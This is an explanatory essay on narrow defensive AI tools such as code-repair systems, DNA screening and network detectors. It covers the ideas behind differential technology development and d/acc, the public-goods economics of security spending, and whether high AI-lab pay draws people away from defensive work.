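# Funding, incentives and adoption gaps for narrow defensive AI tools

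## What is a narrow defensive AI tool, and when does it protect anyone?

A narrow defensive AI tool is an AI system that does one protective job. Some find and repair software flaws, while others monitor networks for intruders or check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. These tools differ from general models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which developers train for many tasks at once.

A code-repair system searches a program's source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Suppose the program asks for a visitor's name and copies it into a slot in memory with room for 64 characters, without checking its length. An attacker can type a much longer name, overwrite the memory next to the slot and, with some skill, take control of the computer. The system finds the unchecked copy and writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. The patch might be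 a single line that rejects long names.

Another defense is to screen DNA orders. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, pointed out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that a customer can design a DNA sequence, send it to a company and have the result within five days. Screening programs usually compare each order with a list of known pathogens. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on speeding up protective technologies, expects that lists will not be enough and that benchtop DNA-making machines will need new safeguards of their own. An AI model could help by estimating what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

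The third example is a detector that monitors a water plant's operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves) and learns what normal traffic looks like. If a laptop that has never sent a command before sends one at three in the morning to increase the chlorine dose, the detector raises an alarm.

"Narrow" refers to a tool's task and permissions, and many narrow tools run a general model inside. The code-repair system might pass each file to a general model with instructions to look for memory errors, then run the program's tests on whatever patch comes back. The surrounding software makes the system narrow by letting it read one project and propose changes to it, but not publish those changes, send email or touch another machine. Some makers choose an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so that a utility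 can keep its data on its own computers. People disagree about how much of such a tool's power comes from the general model, and the answer affects whether anyone needs to fund the tool separately.

### From a flaw to a protected computer

A software defence has to pass through five steps, and different people usually do them.

1. Find the flaw. A security researcher, an employee of the software's vendor or an AI tool notices that the program can misbehave.
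2. Confirm it. Someone checks whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it, a job that security workers call triage. In a company a security team does this. In open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change, it tends to fall to the maintainer, the person who looks after the project and decides which changes go in, often without pay.
3. Write the fix. The maintainer, a volunteer or a tool writes the patch and tests that it removes the flaw without breaking something else.
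4. Release it. The maintainer accepts the patch and publishes a new version. Companies that ship the project inside their own products then have to put out updates too.
5. Install it. Whoever runs the software replaces the old version. A phone may do this overnight. In a factory an engineer may have to wait for a day when the machines can stop.

News of a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, so most researchers follow some form of coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainer about the flaw privately and publish it only after a fix or a deadline.

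Nobody is safer until the fifth step. Users who install the patch are protected, but its release can temporarily increase the risk to those who are slow to update, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

It also follows that speeding up one step helps only when the next step can handle the extra work. If a tool reports 500 possible flaws a month to a maintainer who can check 20, an improved version that reports 1,000 would lengthen the maintainer's queue without making users safer. A tool that checked the reports would help more, at least until it confirmed flaws faster than the maintainer could fix them.

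The other two examples involve no patch but have a similar last step. An alarm protects the water plant if somebody on the night shift sees it and has the authority to close a valve. A DNA screen protects the public if the company runs it, but less so if customers it refuses can go to another company.

A biological defence also takes several steps. Someone detects an outbreak, laboratories identify the pathogen, scientists design a test, drug or vaccine, regulators approve it and manufacturers make it. As with software, the defence protects people only once they use it, for example by taking the vaccine or wearing a mask.

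### Where the idea of favouring defence comes from

Attempts to tilt technology towards defence go back a long way. Sandberg's earliest case is the Mohist school in China's Warring States era, whose members spread knowledge of siege defence to make aggressive war impractical. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, began the modern argument. Bostrom was thinking about self-replicating machines of molecular size that could destroy the biosphere. He doubted that a ban on any commercially attractive technology could be fully enforced, and a single breach of this one could be enough to cause that disaster. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards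 of other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be deployed before many independent powers had the means of attack. A defence that exists only in a laboratory does not meet that condition.

Sandberg's survey of past bans gives this some historical support. Bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because the materials and key components are hard to get. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code and algorithms travel easily. Software for attacking computers looks much more like encryption than like uranium. Sandberg adds that a ban fails if one actor defects, whereas a useful defence needs only one funder who sees its value.

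*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which Sandberg co-authored, brought the idea to a wider academic audience. Its model was clean energy, where governments and companies pushed low-emission technologies ahead to limit the harm from fossil fuels. The paper separates risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies lower the danger around it without changing it, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less risk. In everyday talk, "defensive" has a broader meaning. The water-plant detector is defensive in the paper's strict sense, but a DNA screen changes how the risky service works and so looks more like a safety technology. Rewriting an old program in a language that rules out whole classes of memory error would be a substitute.

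The claim has become more modest over time. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* proposed a "principle" for responsible innovation. By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues were describing it as one lens among others, useful for generating options that then need wider scrutiny. The peer-reviewed version (Sandbrink et al., 2024) is titled *Risk-sensitive innovation*. All versions depend on someone being able to foresee what a technology will do and someone being able to change when it arrives. The paper finds that both are "sometimes" possible, which is a weak but probably honest claim.

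Buterin popularised the idea in *My techno-optimism*, arguing that technology has done enormous good but that its direction still matters, because maximising profit will not by itself produce protective technologies. He called his programme d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. It covers physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the defence of public information. Decentralisation is the main difference from Bostrom, who listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it could help to enforce rules, whereas Buterin considers it a danger. A screening system that one government controlled in secret might satisfy Bostrom's definition but would not satisfy Buterin's.

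Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), opens with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Owners of pocket air testers can download an update for the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. The disease disappears, though, because about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and because buildings already filter their air. The 60 per cent figure is invented, but the outcome in Buterin's own illustration still depends on how many people use the tools.

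### Dual use and other doubts

The main doubt is whether anyone can say which technologies are defensive. Many are dual use, meaning they can serve both protection and attack. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) collects several difficult cases. A missile shield seems defensive, but critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" plan argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Vaccines can become weapons if one group withholds them from another, though Nielsen still counts them as defensive on the whole. He also found well-informed people who thought it was obvious whether brain-computer interfaces are defensive, but disagreed on the answer. He considers the question urgent because funders already choose projects based on whether they think the technology is defensive.

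Buterin conceded in his first essay that the sorting would be imperfect, and argued that unclear edges do not refute a principle, any more than they refute the idea of freedom. That seems right for smoke alarms, but it is less reassuring for software security, where the line is less clear. Nielsen's earlier *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) went further and called most technologies dual use in some sense. People inside the d/acc movement also admit the difficulty. *d/acc ecosystem funding and mapping defensive tech*, from Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source projects, gives the example of AI that detects network threats but can also be used for surveillance. With small changes, the water-plant detector could record what every employee does.

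In software, some steps are more clearly defensive than others. Attackers and defenders look for vulnerabilities in the same way, and the best proof that a flaw is real is often a working attack. Writing a patch mostly helps defenders, although releasing it gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Helping a hospital install the patch is of almost no use to an attacker. An AI system that only finds flaws is therefore the hardest to call defensive, and its effect depends on who holds it and how quickly the flaws are patched and the patches installed. A state could also create the software equivalent of a missile shield by finding a flaw, patching its own computers and telling nobody else, which would give it both a defence and a weapon.

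Sandberg thinks the approach should work best when a tool acts directly on the problem, builds on an existing technical core and spreads easily. He expects less from general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to foresee. By these criteria, a patch writer does well, a general model does badly, and a narrow tool with a general model inside falls somewhere between them, depending largely on the limits on its permissions.

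Another worry is that defences will not be ready in time. Bostrom hoped that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would shorten the dangerous period before they were. Nielsen calls that "not obvious at all", since the same AI might help attackers more. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that when a small lead in intelligence brings a very large lead in offensive power, no balance between attack and defence may survive. The critique Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who say that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all the good things, and somebody has to slow the dangerous ones.

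That objection reflects a real difference of emphasis. As *Beyond Defensive Technology* observes, d/acc stresses speeding up defence, whereas Bostrom also wanted to slow dangerous technologies. In 2025 Buterin moved partway back towards Bostrom. He supported legal liability for harm that AI causes and, if stronger action proved necessary, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He called both measures stopgaps to buy time for defences.

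### Tools that nobody builds, and tools that nobody uses

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as defensive, two gaps would remain. Some protective tools do not exist because nobody has a good enough reason to build them. Buterin thinks open defensive projects need money from outside the market, because a tool that avoids central control is hard to charge for. Nielsen agrees that safety is in short supply but complains that d/acc includes no account of how the market should change. The shortage differs by field. Kevin Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Market Map*, judged digital defences such as cryptography fairly mature and physical protection, including biosecurity, underdeveloped. His map leans towards cryptocurrency projects, so it may overstate how mature digital defences are.

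The other gap is between a working tool or patch and its use, measured in months or in the share of users who go without. Money and official orders do not always close it. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a code lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. The technology worked and the order to use it was clear, but the military resented the locks, and installation lagged for many years. Even after installation, Sandberg notes, someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

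## Why would markets build too few defensive tools?

Markets may build too few defensive tools, even though organisations already spend billions on computer security. The usual explanation is that some kinds of protection are public goods, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. For example, anyone can download a patch to open-source code, and the ten-thousandth copy works as well as the first.

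### The public-goods calculation

Let C be the cost of making a tool, and let b₁, b₂, … bₙ be what it is worth to each of its n users. The tool is worth making if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C

but a buyer acting alone pays only if that buyer's own benefit is larger than C. When the sum exceeds C and every single benefit falls short of it, nobody builds a tool that would have been worth building.

Suppose 2,000 organisations use an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An AI system to find and repair its memory errors would cost $400,000 and save each organisation $1,500 in expected losses. The total benefit is $3 million, more than seven times the cost, but no organisation will spend $400,000 to save itself $1,500. If they split the bill, each would pay only $200. But once the maintainer publishes the patches, an organisation that paid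 nothing can download them too, which economists call free riding.

If a cloud company also runs the library on a million machines and would save $450,000, it pays for the whole system, and the other 2,000 get the repairs free. But if it would take another $100,000 to repair the older versions that small organisations still run, and the company uses none of them, it has no financial reason to pay for that work, so those versions stay broken.

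The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because volunteers write a great deal of open-source software without waiting for anyone to cover C. They do it because they enjoy the work, want the reputation or need the program themselves. It is less clear that these motives extend to repetitive work such as checking dozens of bug reports a week.

### What a seller can and cannot charge for

Many security products are easy to sell. The company that makes the water plant's detector can license it and switch it off if the plant stops paying. It has much less to sell when the product is a repaired version of code that everyone may copy. Warnings have a similar problem. If a bank notices a new kind of break-in and tells other banks which addresses the attackers used, anyone who hears second-hand is just as well protected. People do make money from related services, such as support contracts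 or warnings that arrive a day early, but nothing obliges them to spend it on the shared code.

Even when a defensive tool is sold, some of its benefits go to people other than the buyer. Attackers sometimes take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. The harm to Amazon is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision.

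*Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) goes further and treats cybersecurity as a whole as a public good, like public health. People who get vaccinated also protect neighbours who can't be, which is why governments pay for vaccination programmes. Similarly, a company that sets up email authentication, which checks that a message really comes from the address it shows, spares other people some forged emails. A bank that strengthens its defences against state hackers forces them to invent new techniques, which makes their later attacks on others more expensive. Dykstra and Yurcik want the US government to run a national system modelled on disease surveillance, with standard definitions and incident reports, research funding and tests of which defences work. They think these tests could be easier to run than medical ones, because technicians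 can wipe and restart an infected computer.

"Public good" seems the right label for shared warnings and defenses against email forgery, but it is too broad for an industry in which most products are sold. A firewall, for example, mainly protects its owner. Dykstra and Yurcik also point out that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year or which measures demonstrably reduce risk. If so, nobody can measure the underinvestment either, and their case for it has to rest on incentives alone.

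Inventors keep little of the value even of things they can sell. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on profits and productivity from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. Competitors copy, prices fall and customers get the rest. At that rate, the maker of the hypothetical repair system would collect about $66,000 of its $3 million value and never recover the $400,000. Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and some sellers do far better. It also covers every kind of innovation, so it is a reason to expect too little invention in general, rather than a particular shortage of defensive tools.

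### Best shot, total effort and weakest link

How much harm free riding does depends on how people's efforts combine. The traditional assumption was that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out what changes when they do not, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. Varian uses the example of a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on all the work its builders put in, protection depends on total effort. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

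In Varian's model, each person i chooses an effort xᵢ to maximise

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Here vᵢ is what a working system is worth to that person, cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort, and P is the probability that the system works. F is the effort that counts, which, depending on the case, is the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest single effort or the largest single effort.

Some invented numbers illustrate the differences. Assume that each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, so that the chance of failure after F units is e^−F. A person working alone will stop when the remaining risk equals c/v, where c is the cost of a unit and v is the value they have at stake, because after that another unit costs more than it saves. Suppose 100 users each have $10,000 at stake and a unit of effort costs any of them $1,000. Left to themselves, they will stop when the risk falls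 to 10 per cent.

| What protection depends on | Risk the users settle for | Best risk for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, 100 identical users | 10% | 0.1% |
| Weakest link, 100 identical users | 10% | 10% |
| Weakest link, one user with only $2,000 at stake | 50% | about 10% |

With total effort, a single $1,000 unit protects all 100 users, who together have $1 million at stake, so the group should continue until the risk is 0.1 per cent. Nobody has a reason to go that far alone. With a weakest link, an improvement requires everyone to do another unit, which costs the group $100,000. The ratio of cost to stake is then the same for the group as for each member, and the users arrive at the best result without any help. Varian proves this for any number of identical users. (They could also get stuck at a lower level, since no one gains by exceeding the lowest effort, but Varian considers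 the best of these outcomes the likely one.)

If one of the 100 users is instead a clinic with only $2,000 at stake, the clinic stops once the risk is down to 50 per cent, and the other 99 have no reason to do more. In Varian's weakest-link case, the user with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the level of effort for everyone. When users' costs differ, adding more users makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive.

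Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage in the weakest-link case than in the ordinary total-effort case, where contributions add up, and more damage in the best-shot case. In Varian's model, best shot and total effort are equivalent because one person ends up doing all the work in both. Harrison and Hirshleifer began from the observation that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and their experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported Hirshleifer's ordering.

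Inventing a defensive tool is close to a "best-shot" problem, in which the result depends mostly on the best single effort. If one team builds a program that reliably repairs memory errors and lets others use it, nine worse programs add little. The shortage may be severe because everyone can wait for someone else to go first, but one government, charity or company with enough money can end it. Hirshleifer described the best-shot case as a single prize that anybody's effort has a chance of winning, so that funder has a reason to back several teams.

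Finding and fixing flaws in shared code is closer to total effort, since every hour of work helps, no matter who does it. Varian shows that the wrong person may do the work. A bank with a lot at stake might pay its own engineers $5,000 to repair a flaw in the compression library, while the maintainer, who knows the code, could do it for $1,000 but has little to gain. Both would be better off if the bank paid the maintainer to do it.

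Under the same equations, people in the total-effort case cut their own work by one unit for each unit that somebody else supplies. A grant that buys less work than the most motivated user would have done anyway therefore adds no security and only saves that user money. To add protection, a grant has to pay for more work than that, or for work that no large user wants.

Installing patches resembles a weakest-link problem when a break-in at one organisation opens a way into others, for example through a shared supplier or a connected network. The comparison is weaker for an isolated clinic, which mostly endangers itself and its patients by skipping an update. Where the comparison holds, one funder cannot solve the problem by inventing something, because every user has to act. In the invented example, a payment of about $810 would persuade the clinic to match the others, who would together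 be roughly $237,000 better off. But real funders seldom know who the weakest user is, and when one catches up, another takes its place. The total payment grows with the number of laggards, whereas the cost of inventing a tool is paid once.

### How much should a company spend on itself?

Even a company that bears all the consequences of its own breaches should leave a good deal of risk in place. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the standard calculation. Let L be the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, and S(z, v) the probability that remains after the company spends z. The company chooses z to maximise

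[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

so it keeps spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb looked at two families of breach function. In one, the remaining probability is v/(αz + 1)^β, and in the other it is v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. For both families they proved that the best z is less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL. It is often much lower.

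They illustrate the first family with L = $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1. If half of all attacks would succeed, the company expects to lose $200,000 and should spend about $41,400, which cuts the success rate from 50 to about 35 per cent. In the second family, a company should spend nothing more on data that is already very safe or extremely exposed. With the same L and α, the cut-offs are success rates of about 10 and 70 per cent. Neglecting a system can therefore be a rational choice for its owner.

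The 37 per cent figure depends on the model's conditions, and relaxing one of them can raise the best level of spending to as much as the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assumed no lump-sum start-up costs, and did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses.

L counts only the company's own losses, which matters for defensive tools because a breach can also harm others. Suppose a breach would also cost its customers and suppliers $1.2 million, again allowing for the chance of an attack. The total is then $1.6 million, and with the same breach function the best spending is about $183,000, more than four times what the company would choose. A company can therefore follow Gordon and Loeb's advice and still spend much too little from everyone else's point of view. One possible remedy is to make the company liable for the other $1.2 million.

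### Buyers who cannot tell good tools from bad

A different problem affects even products that protect only their buyer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which only sellers know which cars are faulty. Anderson's version has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

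Anderson thought security products work in much the same way. A water plant that buys a detector sees no alerts whether the detector is excellent or useless, at least until someone breaks in. A company that spends twice as much to build a better one may not be able to charge more for it. Managers make this worse when they choose a big supplier to avoid blame. Anderson and Moore wrote that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so the market does not reward developers for the extra effort.

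Independent testing should help, but it matters who pays for it. In Anderson's account, the US government once evaluated the products it meant to rely on. A later European scheme had vendors pay for their own evaluations, and the international Common Criteria copied it. This gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. According to Anderson and Moore, some evaluation schemes were so badly run that "approved" products were less secure than randomly chosen ones.

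The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) offers a rival diagnosis. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, but security vendors may be as ignorant as their customers, which would make this a "market for silver bullets". The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered. If vendors do know the quality of their products, an honest tester only has to make them reveal it, but if nobody knows, someone first has to work out how to measure it, which is close to what Dykstra and Yurcik ask for.

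The problem is probably milder for code-repair systems than for detectors. A buyer can plant known flaws in a program, run the repair system and count how many it fixes without breaking anything. Tests of detectors are less convincing, because the real attacker will try something that was not in the test.

### The case that companies spend too much

None of this proves that private security spending is too low, and some of it may be too high. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers attackers who choose victims based on how valuable they are and how easy they are to break into. A company that improves its defences then sends some of the attackers elsewhere. Imagine two similar companies and one gang that will attack whichever looks easier. The first company spends $50,000 on a better detector, so the gang turns to the second. The second then spends $50,000 too, and the gang again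 faces two equal targets. Each purchase made sense to its buyer, but the combined $100,000 achieved nothing unless the detectors were good enough to make the gang give up.

The comparison with public health breaks down here. A vaccinated person does not send the virus in search of someone else.

Bono expects companies to invest too much in private defence but too little in shared signals. Some attack campaigns show up only when someone compares events across many organisations, which no company can do by spending more on its own network. Each contributor to a common pool improves detection for everybody but receives only its own share of the benefit, so the pool will be too small. Bono acknowledges that this under-investment claim is more tentative. The over-investment result follows from the way attackers pick targets, which earlier economists had analysed. The under-investment claim extends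 a formal model of a single defender by analogy, and Bono has not derived an equilibrium with many defenders that contains both.

Other models also predict too little private defence. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues reached this conclusion in 2015 for attacks that spread from one company to another. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reach it in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) for financial firms whose AI agents share an underlying model. In their analysis, each firm underinvests in prevention by an amount proportional to how far its failure could spread through the system.

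These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how attacks travel. A company will buy too few defences if break-ins spread from victim to victim, because its defences also protect its neighbours. It may buy too many if attackers can easily switch targets, because its defences then divert attacks to its neighbours. Real attackers do both. A ransomware gang that picks a wealthy victim may get in through that victim's poorly protected supplier, which gives the wealthy company a reason to care whether the supplier patches its software.

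Large vendors also reduce the problem of shared warnings. A vendor with thousands of customers can learn from an attack on one and sell the lesson to the rest. Bono thinks pooling information on this scale will become important. But it leaves out non-customers, and the vendor has little reason to share what it sees with rivals.

### Where to expect the shortage

The theory doesn't predict a shortage of products that rich companies can buy to protect themselves, such as detectors for banks. If anything, there may be too many of these products, of uneven quality.

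Repairs to open-source code are likely to be scarce, especially for code that thousands of small users share and no large one depends on. A rough test is whether the biggest user's own savings would cover the cost of the tool. If they would, somebody has probably built it or will. If not, the tool may need outside money even when it is worth many times its cost. Warnings that reach people outside one vendor's customer list should also be scarce, as should honest measurements of which defences work. Such measurements would help every buyer but might embarrass the vendors best placed to pay for them.

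Tools for organisations whose failures mostly hurt other people are likely to be underbuilt too. A small water utility budgets for its own losses, not for the illness or disruption a failure could cause in the town. A vendor deciding what to build considers only that budget, so it makes tools for banks instead.

Better tools will not end slow installation unless they make defence easier for the worst-placed users. In the weakest-link example, halving the cost of effort for the 99 better-placed users changes nothing, because the clinic still stops reducing its risk at 50 per cent. Halving it for the clinic alone cuts the risk to 25 per cent for all 100.

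## Do general-model labs draw away the people who would build defensive tools?

A funder who pays for a missing defensive tool still has to find people to build it. The best candidates understand both software security and machine learning, and the companies that train general models want them too. The worry is that universities, governments and small defensive projects cannot match the pay, computing power and prestige these labs offer.

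Hiring by general-model labs weakens defence only if four things are true. The labs must offer much more than other employers do. People who would otherwise have built defensive tools must accept. The projects they leave or never join must fail to replace them. And their work at the lab must protect the public less than the work they gave up. The evidence for the first condition is strong, but the evidence for the other three is thin.

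### What the labs pay

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, used the company's filing for its public share sale to report average compensation of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. At OpenAI, stock-based pay alone averaged $1.5 million in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

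These averages cover everyone from lawyers to chip specialists, so job adverts for security work make a better comparison. Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team* offered $320,000 to $485,000 for work in the group that studies what its models can do in cybersecurity. Its advert *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* offered $485,000 to $690,000.

In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, a British charity for AI research, was looking for someone to build AI agents that protect old industrial control systems. Operators of power and water networks often can't patch these systems without risking a shutdown or losing a safety certificate. The agents are a clear example of a narrow defensive tool. The institute offered £45,505 to £51,241 on a 12-month contract. At around $1.30 to the pound, the bottom of Anthropic's range is nearly five times the top of the institute's.

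That overstates the gap somewhat, because San Francisco is expensive and the two jobs may require different levels of experience. But Anthropic also pays its fellowship trainees in Britain £2,310 a week, a rate of about £120,000 a year, which is more than twice what the engineer protecting the water supply earns. It provides around $15,000 a month for computing as well.

Some government jobs pay more. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. It also promises early access to new models and ample computing power, so labs aren't the only place to get those. Pay at security start-ups is harder to compare because much of it comes as shares that may end up worthless.

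### Where the defenders went

The clearest recent loss of defenders has been at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical services such as water and power, and it has little to do with AI labs. MeriTalk reported in June 2026 that CISA had 2,389 employees, down from about 3,300 in January 2025. Utility Dive had earlier counted at least 998 people who quit, lost their jobs or transferred, 65 of them after receiving forced reassignments to other agencies.

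The agency's troubles were mostly political. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) linked buyouts and budget cuts to President Trump's frustration with a former CISA director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. A second article in MeriTalk attributed the losses to layoffs and to voluntary departures during a 76-day shutdown of the agency's parent department. None of these accounts attributes the losses to recruitment by AI companies. Some who left voluntarily may have joined one, but no public record seems to show where they went.

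Staff losses at CISA seem to have damaged defence, whatever their cause. Greig (2026), *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that state and local officials complain of slower responses and less support from the agency. It also reports that David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware, has left. In August 2026 Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to study the cuts. They wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. An audit that also recorded where departing staff went would help show whether general-model labs are drawing them away.

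If anything, the cuts should have made experienced defenders easier for other employers to hire, at least for a while. But many CISA staff advise organisations and coordinate responses, and people who are good at that may not be able to build AI systems.

Beyond CISA there are only anecdotes. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, a year after it hired them with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. The case suggests how high offers can go and that money doesn't always keep people, but it isn't clearly connected to defence. There seems to be no public count of job moves among biosecurity researchers, and nobody appears to have counted how many people build defensive AI tools.

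### What universities reward

Papers are easier to count than people, and the counts point to a cause unrelated to lab salaries. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) examines studies of attacks on AI systems, such as fooling an image classifier or extracting private data from a chatbot, and studies of how to prevent them. Securing AI systems is a different job from using AI to protect ordinary software, but many of the same people could do either.

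Zhang took 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, long reviews that organise what a field has learned, and sorted the works they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could calculate the ratio for only 15 of them, where it averaged 2.15 to 1.

Both numbers depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on attacks that work without seeing inside a model, lists 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees that a model will resist tampering, lists 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting a paper once for each review that lists it, the overall ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.4. It drops to 1.1 without the first of these reviews and rises to 1.9 without the second. The 2.15 is an average of ratios,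 so a few lopsided surveys raise it. Pooling all the papers in the same 15 surveys gives about 1.7. Attack papers probably outnumber defence papers, but we don't know by how much.

The 16 reviews cover 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security conferences and journals. The split is closer to even in AI conferences and journals, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. At USENIX Security, a leading security conference, attack papers outnumber defence papers by 3.5 to 1, while at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, there are slightly more defence papers. Reviewers' habits therefore seem to matter as well as the subject. Computer-vision conferences weaken this pattern somewhat, since they have an even higher share of attack papers than security conferences.

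Zhang's main explanation is that reviewers hold attack and defence papers to different standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model noticeably worse. Even then, somebody may break it the next year. Companies also keep many of their defences private, so the published record may make defence look scarcer than it is.

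This gives a doctoral student a reason to study attacks long before any lab makes an offer. Even if the labs stopped hiring, universities might produce few defensive tools.

Zhang also considers the objection that more defence papers would not help much because the real obstacle is engineering. A defence may work in a paper but slow a system down, cost too much or require new hardware. Zhang accepts that this may be right in some areas, and so asks for more than papers, including support for deployment and maintenance. But Zhang replies that private engineering alone does not give the field shared knowledge of what works. Zhang leaves open which incentives would change this.

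If engineering is the obstacle, the hardest people to find may be those willing to maintain an unglamorous tool for five years, work that universities also rarely reward.

### When a move to a lab helps defence

Labs also employ people who build defensive tools. The goals in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* include "building the defenses that matter", and the team leader's job is to publish research and to build and deploy defences. Engineers there can use the lab's newest models before outsiders get them, and if the lab releases their tools, outsiders benefit too. A talented engineer might protect far more people at a lab than in a university group that has to ration its computing time.

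In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion piece, Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University say they think AI companies have partly filled the gap left by cuts to agencies like CISA. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet aim to shore up critical infrastructure and open-source software. But Ji and Lohn argue that the labs help with only one part of the problem, since their models find flaws and write patches. The harder job is making sure the patches work and installing them on fragile systems that have to run all the time. By that argument, an engineer who leaves the Turing Institute's project to find more flaws at a lab moves from scarce work to work that is already speeding up.

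AI also reduces the number of experts that a tool needs, which lowers staff costs if the team shrinks by a larger factor than pay rises. Suppose (the figures are invented) a code-repair system once took eight specialists at $200,000 a year each, or $1.6 million, and competition from labs then triples their pay to $600,000. If AI assistants let two people do the work, the cost falls to $1.2 million. If it still takes three, the cost rises to $1.8 million.

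That calculation works for a project that can pay the going rate. A public institute whose pay scale stops at £51,241 can't hire even one person at $600,000. Pay caps may therefore harm public projects more than the price rise does, because they prevent a tool from being built rather than just making it more expensive.

### How to tell displacement from complement

The two possibilities are displacement, in which labs take people away from defence, and complement, in which the move strengthens it. Let D be the protection that someone would have added outside the lab, L what they add inside it, and R what their replacement adds in the old job. The move harms defence only if

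L + R < D

If the old job stays empty, R is zero. If the person would otherwise have worked in advertising, D is zero and the lab's hire takes nothing away from defence.

Nobody has measured these three quantities, but some of the data would be easy to collect. Exit surveys at agencies and universities could record where people go, and employers could publish how long defensive posts stay empty. If vacancies last longer after a lab opens an office nearby, and longer for machine-learning posts than for other technical ones, that would be good evidence of displacement. L is the hardest to estimate, but a rough measure would compare how many of a person's fixes maintainers accepted and users installed in the years before and after the move.

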